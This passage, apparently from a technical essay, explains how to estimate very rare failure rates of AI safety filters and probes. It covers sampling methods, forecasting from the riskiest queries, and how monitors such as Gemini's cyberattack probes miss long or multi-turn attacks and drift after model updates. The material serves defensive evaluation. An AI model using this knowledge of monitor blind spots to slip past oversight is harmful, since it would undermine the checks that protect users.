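Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were 3/n or higher, a test of n runs would show no failures at most 5% of the time. For example, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that looked for misgrading, among other behaviours, and found none in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 930.

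The table assumes one rater per output, 30 seconds per label and pay of $20 an hour.

| Failure rate to rule out | Outputs needed, with no failures | Labelling time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 25 hours | $500 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 25,000 hours | $500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 25 million hours | $500 million |

The last row would keep 12,500 people busy for a year.

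To have a good chance of passing such a test, a filter must have a true failure rate well below the target. If the true rate is one in 2 million, a test of 3 million outputs will contain at least one failure 78% of the time. Even at one in 10 million, it will contain one 26% of the time. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to 4.7/n. If the developers retrain the classifier on that failure, they need a new sample for the next test, because a clean result on data used for training means little.

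Developers could spread the labelling over the life of the product. At 10,000 labels a day, they would reach 3 million in 300 days. But by then, a service with 4 billion outputs a day would have produced 1.2 trillion outputs, including 1.2 million failures if the failure rate was one in a million.

### Two misses against three

In Redwood's test of 100,033 story snippets, the baseline classifier missed two injuries. A repeat of the test could easily have given none or five. If rare, independent events have an expected count of λ, the probability of seeing exactly k of them is e^(−λ)λᵏ/k!. Two or more misses would happen less than 2.5% of the time if λ were below 0.24, and two or fewer would happen less than 2.5% of the time if λ were above 7.2, so the 95% interval for λ is 0.24 to 7.2.

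Missed injuries make up between 0.0002% and 0.007% of all 100,033 snippets, a 30-fold range. As a share of the 2,447 injuries, they make up between 0.01% and 0.3%, so the classifier may have between two and a half and four nines of reliability.

The interval for three misses is 0.0006% to 0.009%, which overlaps almost completely with the interval for two. If two equally good classifiers each had an expected count of 2.5 misses and were tested on separate sets of snippets, their counts would differ 82% of the time. Redwood tested all its classifiers on the same snippets, so only the snippets on which they disagreed can show which is better. The difference between three misses and two may be due to a single snippet, which is too little evidence to rank the classifiers.

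Detecting a real improvement takes far more data. Suppose a new classifier misses half as many injuries as the baseline. To have an 80% chance of showing this in separate tests, each test would have to be large enough for the baseline to miss about 47 injuries. At Redwood's rate, that means about 2.4 million snippets for each classifier.

### Limits on the miss rate and the threshold

The rule of three also applies to the miss rate, but then n counts only bad items. To show that a classifier misses fewer than one unsafe recipe in a million, the app's developers would need about 3 million labelled unsafe recipes, and the classifier would have to reject every one. At a base rate of 1%, they would have to label 300 million recipes to find that many. Labelling only the recipes the classifier accepts hardly helps. At a miss rate of one in a million, about one accepted recipe in 100 million is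 unsafe, and ruling out a higher share than that takes nearly 300 million labels.

Evaluators could collect unsafe recipes more easily by searching for them or having a model write them. But they would then measure the miss rate on those recipes, which may differ from the miss rate on the generator's own mistakes.

Choosing a threshold takes as much data as testing one. Suppose the developers score n new unsafe recipes and set the threshold just below the lowest score. The next unsafe recipe is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 recipes, so it has a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring lowest and getting through. The 95% limit on the miss rate is again about 3/n, or 0.3% with 1,000 unsafe recipes. For a limit of one in a million, the threshold would depend on the lowest score among 3 million unsafe recipes, and one safe recipe mislabeled as unsafe could set it far too low.

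### What a clean record predicts

The same arithmetic applies to any system that must almost never fail. If a flight-control program must fail less than once in a billion hours, ruling out a higher rate takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years on 1,000 test rigs.

A clean record also says little about a much longer future. Suppose a developer knows nothing about the failure rate in advance and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n outputs without a failure, the chance that the next m will also have none is

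(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After n clean outputs, the chance that the next n will all be clean is about one half. After a million clean outputs, the chance that the next billion will all be clean is about one in 1,000.

Developers usually know something about the failure rate before testing, and may have good reasons to expect it to be very low. Most of their confidence then comes from those reasons, because the test can't distinguish one very low rate from another. A million outputs would contain no failures 99.9% of the time if the true rate were one in a billion, and 90% of the time if it were one in 10 million.

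### Labelling more where the risk is higher

Developers can use fewer labels by checking the riskiest outputs more often, a method called stratified sampling. They sort the accepted outputs into bands by the classifier's score and label a random sample from each band, taking a larger share from the high-scoring bands. They then multiply each band's failure rate by its share of all outputs and add up the results.

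Suppose a million accepted recipes include 10 unsafe ones, and nine of those are among the 10,000 with the highest scores. The developers label all 10,000 of these and a random 100,000 of the rest. They find the nine but probably miss the tenth. If they had instead labeled 110,000 recipes chosen at random from the full million, they would have found about one unsafe recipe on average.

The upper limit barely improves, though. By the rule of three, the 990,000 low-scoring recipes may contain up to 30 unsafe ones, so the total could be as high as 39 in a million, compared with a limit of 43 in a million from one failure in a random sample of 110,000.

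The method also depends on the scores to show where the misses are. If unsafe fried rice scores as low as buttered toast, it will be in the large band that the developers sample thinly. They might find more of these misses by sorting by the scores of a second model that makes different mistakes.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling draws outputs from a modified generator, called the proposal, that fails much more often than the original. It then counts each failure as less than one, weighting it by its probability under the original generator divided by its probability under the proposal.

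Suppose the app's generator produces a certain dangerous stew once in a million recipes, and the proposal produces it once in 100. Each stew then has a weight of 1/10,000. A sample of 1,000 recipes from the proposal will contain about 10 stews, so the estimated rate is 10 × 1/10,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million, which is correct. Plain sampling would have needed millions of recipes for a similar estimate.

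Now suppose the original also writes a dangerous rice dish twice in a million recipes, but the proposal writes it only once in a billion. The true failure rate is three in a million. Nearly every sample of 1,000 recipes will miss the rice dish and give an estimate of about one in a million. About one sample in a million will contain the rice dish, with a weight of 2,000, and the estimated failure rate will be about 2, which is impossible for a probability. The average estimate over all possible samples still equals the true rate, but the developer has only one sample and can't tell from it that the rice dish is missing.

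This problem is worse for language models, because an output's weight is the product of one ratio per token (a word or part of a word). If each ratio is 1.2, the weight of a 50-token output is about 9,100.

A good proposal therefore has to make every kind of failure more common by a similar factor. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapt a method from physics in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They score outputs on some scale, such as how hard a story is to read, and shift the model's probabilities towards one end of it. They then combine samples taken at several strengths of shift, each covering a different part of the scale.

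Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead train a copy of the model to fail more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original's probabilities. The training needs no examples of the failure, only a signal that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting data, the signal might be the probability of a delete command. If the signal is low for some kind of failure, the copy may rarely produce that kind, and the penalty can't correct this.

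They tested the method on two small models, mostly with simple events such as a given token appearing in the output. The true rates of these events are easy to check, because the model's probabilities measure how close each output came to containing the token. For tokens that appear in between one in 10 million and one in 100 million outputs of 50 tokens, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the rate within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Plain sampling needed about 92 million. Including the training of the proposal, the method was about 950 times more efficient.

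The saving was much smaller, 11-fold at best, when the event required three tokens in any order, because there are many ways to satisfy that condition. For the most common of these events, which occurred in 0.7% of outputs, the method needed about 146 times as much computation as plain sampling. Dangerous advice can take far more forms than three tokens in any order, so the 950-fold saving probably won't apply to it.

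### Extrapolating from a model that fails more often

Reichherzer's team estimates how much safety training has reduced a failure by reversing the training. Their method needs the token probabilities of the model before and after training. It has three steps:

1. For each possible next token, calculate how much the training changed its log-probability. Reverse that change, then keep going past the original model, which gives a series of models that fail more and more often.
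2. Use unlabelled outputs to choose how far to go. The failure rate should be high enough to measure but should not yet have begun to level off.
3. Label about 1,000 outputs from the chosen model. The failures give its failure rate, and their token probabilities show how fast that rate changes with the amount of reversal. Extend the trend, as a straight line in the logarithm of the rate, back to the trained model.

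If the failure rate is 12% and each step of reversal multiplies it by five, then the rate five steps back is about 0.004%.

In the main example, a model had to write code that compares two secret codes without leaking information through its running time. Two thousand outputs from the original model typically contained no failures, but 124 of 1,024 outputs from the modified model failed. Across 41 test cases, with failure rates as low as a few in 100,000, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting.

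The same labelled outputs can also give an importance sampling estimate, which allows a direct comparison. The table shows six of the 12 harder test cases. The first column is the share of the target model's failures that also occurred in the sample from the modified model.

| Failures also in the sample | Extrapolated estimate ÷ direct count | Importance sampling estimate ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|
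| 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

When the sample contained few of the target's failures, importance sampling could be wrong by a factor of 77. Extrapolation was usually much closer, but it was eight times too low in one case and five times too high in another. It also relies on the trend staying straight. A developer can't use the first column to choose the better method, because calculating it requires failures that are too rare to collect. Reichherzer and colleagues also tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters, on short pieces of code.

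### Splitting a rare event into stages

An event with a probability of one in a million may be the last of six stages, with one in ten cases advancing to each stage from the one before. A developer can estimate the probability of reaching each stage from the one before using perhaps 1,000 cases, then multiply the six estimates. After each stage, the developer replaces the cases that didn't reach it with varied copies of those that did.

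To do this, the developer needs a score for how close a case is to failing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies the method to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The score is how close a chosen token is to being the model's top prediction. Activations are easier to vary gradually than words, but some that the search finds may not correspond to any real text.

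*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to half-finished outputs. The method starts many outputs with equal weights. At intervals it groups similar outputs, makes extra copies in small groups and drops some from large ones, while keeping each group's total weight the same. If a lone story with a weight of 1/100 becomes four copies, each has a weight of 1/400. The final estimate is the total weight of the outputs that fail. It is correct on average however the outputs are grouped, because the original model writes every continuation.

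The method still needs good groups to be efficient. On a toxic-story task with a failure rate of about one in 80,000, the best version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by a toxicity score alone made it less than half as efficient, because the opening of a story rarely shows how it will end. With random groups, 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero.

This gain is small, but the samples remain useful if the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for failure and reused their old samples. Under the broadest definition, the versions that grouped stories by the model's internal activations gave estimates within about 2% of the reference rate. Two methods that had trained or steered a proposal towards the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low, because their proposals rarely produced the stories that the broader definition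 added.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Most of these methods estimate how often a model fails on a single prompt. A deployed model receives many prompts, and most of the risk may come from a few of them. Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast how bad the worst prompts will be in a much larger deployment.

They first measure each test query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives more information than one response per query, since a query that usually gets a refusal may still have a p of one in 1,000. They convert each p to a score,

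ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and look only at the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, suggests that at the top of many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls along a straight line:

ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. Setting the share to 1/n gives the highest score they would expect among n queries.

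This means −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a p of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 6.1, so the riskiest of 10,000 queries should have a p of about one in 460. For 100,000 queries, the forecast is one in 60. Developers could therefore use a test of 1,000 queries in which the model never misbehaved to predict that a larger set will include a query that makes it misbehave fairly often.

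For the main tests, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to make forecasts for four Claude models, then compared the forecasts with results on much larger sets. In most tests they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less compute than sampling many responses. The table compares their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

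| Forecast | Average error | Average error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with a probability above a cutoff | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The figure was 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If this average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The researchers' method gave forecasts that were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

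In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of the harmful information. The average error was only 0.17, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the researchers varied the developer's instructions to the model. They note that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended use.

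Jones and colleagues made forecasts for deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 queries to 4 billion is a 4-million-fold increase. They expect the method to extend that far, but the ten riskiest queries in a test of 1,000 may provide no information about a kind of query that arrives once in 10 million. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test and deployment draw on the same mix of queries.

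With a filter, the method needs more samples, because p is now the probability that an output is bad and the filter accepts it. If a query produces a bad output half the time and the filter misses one in 1,000 bad outputs, p is one in 2,000, and 100 sampled outputs will usually contain no failures.

### Scoring the estimators

Whether one estimator is better than another depends on how researchers score their errors. If the true rate is one in a million, an estimate of zero has an absolute error of only one in a million, but it would be a disastrous basis for a decision. Squared relative error has a similar problem, since it is 1 for an estimate of zero but 9,801 for an estimate 100 times too high. Yang and colleagues therefore measure errors in factors of ten, treat an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong, and report the error that 95% of estimates stay within.

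Parulekar and Liu argue that the score should also reflect the cost of each kind of mistake. For a true rate q and an estimate p, their penalty is the integral

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from q to p

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, so researchers can compare methods that sometimes give an estimate of zero. The exponent α sets how large the penalty is for underestimating a risk relative to overestimating it. If ε is negligible and α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high. If α is 2, the penalty for the low estimate is nearly five times the penalty for the high one.

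The best method depended on the relative penalties for overestimates and underestimates. On small models, with events as rare as one in a billion, the paper's staged method was the best or tied for the best when the penalties were about equal. When the penalty for underestimates was much larger, an older method that tends to overestimate did better. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer the older method, even though its estimates are usually less accurate.

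Even the reference rates that such comparisons treat as true are uncertain. Parulekar and Liu estimated theirs from about 4.3 billion random inputs, which would contain only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event. The standard error would be 48% of the rate, and reducing it to 10% would take about 100 billion inputs.

### The prompts and the grader behind every estimate

All of these methods estimate the failure rate for a particular set of prompts. A precise estimate for one prompt gives no information about the rate for another, and even a perfect forecast for the current mix of prompts may be wrong once that mix changes. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified limits on harmful behaviour.

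The estimates also depend on the grader, the person or program that decides which outputs count as failures. Most of these methods use a program, and its false flags can outnumber the real failures, just as human raters' can. Importance sampling can't correct this, because it estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's outputs, including the harmless ones. None of these methods can count a kind of failure that the grader always approves.

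## When deployment differs from training

Developers estimate a filter's failure rate before release, and distribution shift can soon make that estimate wrong.

### What can change

Sometimes the inputs change. If the cooking app launches in Brazil, it will get requests in Portuguese for dishes with bitter cassava, which is poisonous unless the cook processes it carefully. Perhaps none of the labelled recipes mention the plant. If the app starts writing weekly meal plans, the classifier has to judge much longer texts, and the danger may come from a combination of steps, such as cooking rice on Monday and leaving it on the counter to eat on Wednesday. Requests also change with the seasons, as people roast turkeys in December and bottle tomatoes in August.

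Extra text can change a classifier's verdict even when the part it has to judge stays the same. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested this by adding retrieved documents, the kind a chatbot looks up before it answers. On average, safety classifiers changed their verdicts on 10.9% of users' requests and 8.4% of models' responses, mostly from right to wrong.

The base rate can change too. Suppose a new version of the app's generator makes the same kinds of mistake as the old one, but five times as often. The filter still misses 0.1% of unsafe recipes and rejects 5% of safe ones, but by the formula for the residual failure rate, the share of unsafe recipes among those that reach users rises from 1.1 to 5.5 in 100,000.

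What counts as a failure can also change after training. If a manufacturer recalls a brand of tahini because of salmonella, a recipe that names the brand becomes unsafe. The recipe's text hasn't changed, so the classifier gives it the same score as before, and any old label marking it safe is now wrong.

Real changes often combine these differences. A new generator version may write in a different style and make fewer, different mistakes. Retrying after each rejection also changes the mix of inputs, and so do people who deliberately look for failures.

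### Why rare failures are so sensitive

Suppose one in a million outputs that pass a service's filter is a failure. A new group of users then arrives and receives 0.01% of these outputs, and 10% of what they receive are failures. Every million outputs now include about 11 failures, 10 among the new group's 100 outputs and about one among the rest, so the failure rate has risen elevenfold.

The change barely affects average accuracy. Even if the filter misjudged every output for the new group, its accuracy would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points. A random sample of 10,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing none from the group and a 90% chance of containing none of the group's failures.

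If one in 100 outputs had been a failure to begin with, the same group would have raised the count from 10,000 to 10,009 per million, an increase too small to matter.

A shift in the classifier's scores has a similar effect. Suppose the scores of unsafe items follow a bell curve, and some change lowers them all by one standard deviation. A filter that used to miss 1% of unsafe items will now miss about 9%, while one that used to miss one in a million will now miss nearly 90 in a million. The same shift multiplies the lower miss rate by a much larger factor.

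### How much worse the failure rate can get

Let P be the mix of cases in testing and Q the mix in deployment. Let F be the set of cases in which a bad output gets past the filter, so P(F) is the failure rate in testing and Q(F) is the rate in deployment. Three standard inequalities bound Q(F). They apply only if F stays the same, so they don't cover a new definition of harm or a change to the classifier.

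The simplest uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two mixes in the probability of any set of cases:

Q(F) ≤ P(F) + total variation distance

This makes no assumption about which cases became more common, and it allows for new ones. In the example above, the new group's cases had never occurred and now make up 0.01% of traffic, so the distance is 0.0001. The failure rate can therefore rise from 1 in a million to at most 101 in a million, which would happen if every output for the new group were a failure.

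A developer who knows that no case has become more than W times as common can use a different limit:

Q(F) ≤ W · P(F)

If W is 10, one failure in a million becomes at most 10 in a million. But this requires every case in deployment to have had some chance of appearing in the test. If bitter cassava could never have appeared there, W is infinite and the inequality puts no limit on the failure rate.

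The third uses the chi-squared divergence, χ². To calculate it, take the ratio of each case's probability in deployment to its probability in testing, subtract 1, square the result and average over the testing mix. Then

Q(F) ≤ P(F) + √(χ² · P(F) · (1 − P(F)))

This also rules out entirely new cases, but it lets a few cases become far more common as long as the average squared relative change is small. With a divergence of 0.01 and a failure rate of one in a million, the square root of their product is about 0.0001, so the failure rate could rise to about one in 10,000. This would require every failure to become 101 times as common and everything else to become 0.01% less common. The relative change for the failures is then 100, and multiplying its square by their original share of one in a million gives 0.01.

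The table shows the largest factor by which failures can become more common under each limit.

| Failure rate in testing | Total variation distance of 0.0001 | W of 10 | Chi-squared divergence of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.01 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 in a million | 101 | 10 | 101 |
| 1 in a billion | about 100,000 | 10 | about 3,200 |

The limits in the last column are worst cases, not predictions. To reach them, a shift would have to favor exactly the inputs the filter gets wrong and no others. Most shifts are not this selective, and some make failures rarer. But shifts and mistakes may still be related, because a shift often brings in unfamiliar cases, and classifiers tend to make more mistakes on those.

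Developers also can't easily turn these inequalities into a guarantee. To confirm that the total variation distance is below one in a million, they would have to rule out any new kind of case that makes up one in a million of their traffic. W and χ² are at least as hard to estimate, since both can depend on cases too rare to appear in any sample.

### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured how badly distribution shift can degrade a classifier intended for a real product. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read activations that the model already computes, so running them takes very little extra compute. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

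The training data consisted of 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 ordinary short requests and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The researchers left out long prompts because training on them takes a lot of computing power. They deliberately made the test sets different from the training data. For example, the ordinary short requests in the test sets came from a different Google product and were all about coding. The researchers made long prompts by putting a short request before, after or in the middle of a large amount of public code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

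The researchers chose each probe's threshold using only short prompts. They minimised a weighted average of the error rates, counting false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as much as misses because real attacks are very rare. They also trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation prompts. That version was often much worse on the test sets than the best of the 100, so the validation prompts were a poor guide to performance after a shift.

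| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Moving-average linear probe | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
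| Attention probe switched to MultiMax after training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
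| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The mean linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. It missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of long ones, because a few harmful sentences barely affect an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code.

An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight in the average, but its miss rate still rose from 10.0% to 87.9%. If it gives each of 100 suspicious tokens 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, those 100 tokens carry 99% of the total weight in a prompt with 900 ordinary tokens, but only 10% in a prompt with 900,000.

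A single summary score can hide this collapse. The attention probe scored 3.53% on the study's overall measure of test error, better than the 4.50% of a related probe that missed none of the long attacks. The related probe scored worse because it flagged 6.5% of ordinary long prompts, and the measure weights false alarms heavily.

Training on long prompts cut the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%. But it made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't all fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe.

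The researchers therefore looked for designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. MultiMax uses several learned scoring rules, called heads, and adds up the highest score that any token gets from each. Adding ordinary code to an attack can't lower these maximums, and two MultiMax designs in the table missed none of the long attacks. But they also flagged 44% and 82% of ordinary long prompts, because a longer prompt contains more harmless tokens that might score highly. If one harmless token in 10 million triggers the probe, the probe will flag 0.01% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and 8.6% of those with 900,000.

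The researchers selected a compromise design for further experiments. It takes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts. When the researchers chose the threshold by counting false alarms 50 times as much as misses, instead of ten times, it flagged only 0.2% of ordinary short prompts but missed 16.7% of short attacks and 10.0% of long ones.

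AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, produced a probe with similar results after trying about 2,500 designs. This is weaker evidence that a design can work under an unexpected shift, because the scores that guided the search included some results on long prompts. The researchers who designed the other probes by hand also knew that they had to solve the problem of length.

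Solving that problem did little to help detect multi-turn attacks. The selected probe still missed 26.3% of them, about three times its miss rate on short attacks. Two designs in the table missed far fewer, but they flagged more than 70% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity.

For comparison, the researchers gave ordinary Gemini models written instructions for classifying the same prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did slightly better on long attacks than on short ones, perhaps because they had learned from a much wider range of text. But Flash Lite's miss rate rose from 11.4% on short attacks to 55.4% on long ones, so using a general language model doesn't guarantee protection from distribution shift. Flash also costs more than 10,000 times as much to run as the selected probe. Rewriting the instructions didn't help much, as none of the eight alternatives reduced both misses and false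 alarms.

None of these classifiers is close to extremely reliable, even on short prompts. Requests to attack a computer system look like requests to defend one, and some of the labels may be wrong. The tests were also small. The published percentages suggest that the long-attack test had 231 prompts, so by the rule of three, a probe that missed none of them could still have a true miss rate as high as 1.3%.

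### Unfamiliar datasets

Developers can look for this kind of weakness before release by testing a classifier on data from a source left out of training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 public datasets and trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. On new prompts from the same datasets, a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a ranking error (the chance that a harmless prompt outscores a malicious one) of 0.4%. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the error was 8.8%, or 22 times as high. On three other models, the error rose from at most 0.2% to between 8% and 17%.

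The probes may have learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. That shortcut works for the eleven datasets that contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. A simple classifier could identify the source of 89% of prompts from the same activations. This can't fully explain the gap, though, because it remained on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

The results were also less predictable than the average suggests. In one dataset, the attacks are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. When this dataset was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of these attacks, but a probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

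A test like this is only a rough guide to deployment, because real traffic may be closer to the training data than a left-out dataset is, or further from it.

### A new version of the generator

An update to the generator can make a probe less reliable even if users send the same prompts, because the new model computes different activations for the same text. A classifier whose only input is text would give that text the same score.

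*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes on two small models that had been updated after the probes were trained. Updates that only stored the model's parameters with less precision, to save memory, raised the ranking error by five percentage points or more in 1.9% of cases. Further training on new data did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method.

Performance fell more at strict thresholds than in the overall ranking. For probes that detect high-stakes situations, ranking error rose by a median of only 1.4 points. But at a false alarm rate of 1%, the share of these situations that the probes caught fell by a median of 11.7 points.

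When Duan retrained the probes on the updated models, they recovered most of the lost performance. This suggests the updates usually moved the relevant information within the activations without destroying it. Developers may therefore be able to repair a probe without new labels by running the same texts through the old and updated models and learning to convert the new activations into the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed a repair, where success meant recovering at least half of the lost performance.

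After the underlying model is updated, a classifier's threshold may no longer give the intended false alarm rate, even if the classifier still ranks prompts about as well as before. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept that threshold when they replaced the underlying model. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case, and fell by at least half in one. The ranking error never changed by more than 0.6 percentage points.

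This is possible because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, adding 1.3 standard deviations to each raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 15%. An update that lowered all the scores would instead make the filter miss more harmful prompts. Users soon complain about false alarms but may never report a miss.

Developers can restore the false alarm rate by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and choosing a new threshold. This needs no new labels, and in the first nine comparisons it brought the average rate back to within 4% of its target. Developers still need labelled bad prompts to measure how many the filter now misses.

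### Preparing for a shift

The most reliable way to prepare for a shift is to train on the kinds of cases that will appear in deployment. This can work very well when developers foresee the shift, as with the attention probe, but it is much less reliable when they don't. Even after training on many different datasets, Fomin's probes did badly on some of those left out.

If deployment only changes the proportions of familiar cases, developers can reweight their existing data. Suppose recipes for bottled vegetables make up 1% of the app's labelled data but 10% of its new traffic. Developers can match the data to the traffic by counting each of those recipes ten times as much and the others slightly less. They can reweight test results in the same way to estimate the new failure rate.

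Reweighting makes the results depend heavily on a few examples. As a rule of thumb, n reweighted examples are worth about n / (1 + χ²) ordinary ones. Here, 100,000 labels would be worth about 55,000. If bottled vegetables had made up only 0.1% of the labelled data, the 100,000 labels would be worth about 9,250. If the data had included no bottled vegetables, there would be no examples of them to reweight.

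Fomin tried seven standard remedies for distribution shift, several of them forms of reweighting. They changed the average result on the left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points, far too little to close the gap. The least successful remedy removed the parts of the activations that best identified each dataset. It raised accuracy on one left-out dataset by 21 points but lowered it on another by 34, probably because some of the removed features also help to identify attacks.

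### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Developers can also train a second classifier to recognise inputs unlike those in the training data, and give a fixed reply to anything it flags. Suppose this detector flags 99% of requests from the new group, which makes up 0.01% of traffic, and 1% of all other requests. The group's failures then fall from 10 to 0.1 per million outputs, and the overall failure rate returns to about one in a million. But about 1% of ordinary requests also get the fixed reply.

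But the detector also has to learn what counts as unfamiliar, and it will miss some cases. Developers can test it only on unfamiliar inputs they thought of, and the next shift may not resemble any of them. If it catches only half of the new group's requests, the failure rate is still about six in a million. Being unfamiliar is also different from being dangerous. Fried rice is a familiar dish, so the detector would pass the unsafe recipe along with the safe ones.

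A classifier can stay confident after it has stopped working, so its confidence is a poor warning sign. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, added artificial noise to a toxicity classifier's numerical inputs. Its ranking became no better than chance, but its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%. Real updates may not behave like this noise.

Some checks have the opposite problem and flag harmless changes. Shire and Kim compared several checks on their first group of updates. A standard test for any change in the scores of harmless prompts caught most of the updates that had disrupted the false alarm rate, but it cleared only 54% of those that hadn't. A rule based on ranking error caught just 2% of the disruptive updates. The best check used the new scores of stored harmless prompts to estimate the false alarm rate at the existing threshold. It caught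 92% of the disruptive updates and cleared 90% of the others. Developers should therefore measure performance at the threshold they use.

### Choosing which way to fail

A filter's design partly determines how it handles cases unlike its training data. On long prompts, the mean linear probe accepted nearly everything, while one of the MultiMax probes rejected nearly everything. If a single miss would be catastrophic, rejecting too much is the safer error, and developers will learn about it from complaints.

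Rejecting unfamiliar inputs most affects the users who are least represented in the training data. If the cooking app rejects every unfamiliar recipe, its new users in Brazil may get almost no recipes. The company will then be under pressure to relax the filter before it has labelled enough Brazilian recipes to do so safely. It is easier to keep the filter strict if developers can collect those labels quickly, or if they open the service to a small share of the new users first.

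### Watching the filter after release

The cheapest thing to monitor is the share of outputs that the filter rejects, which needs no labels. If that share is f, and the miss rate β and false alarm rate α haven't changed, the base rate is

π = (f − α) / (1 − α − β)

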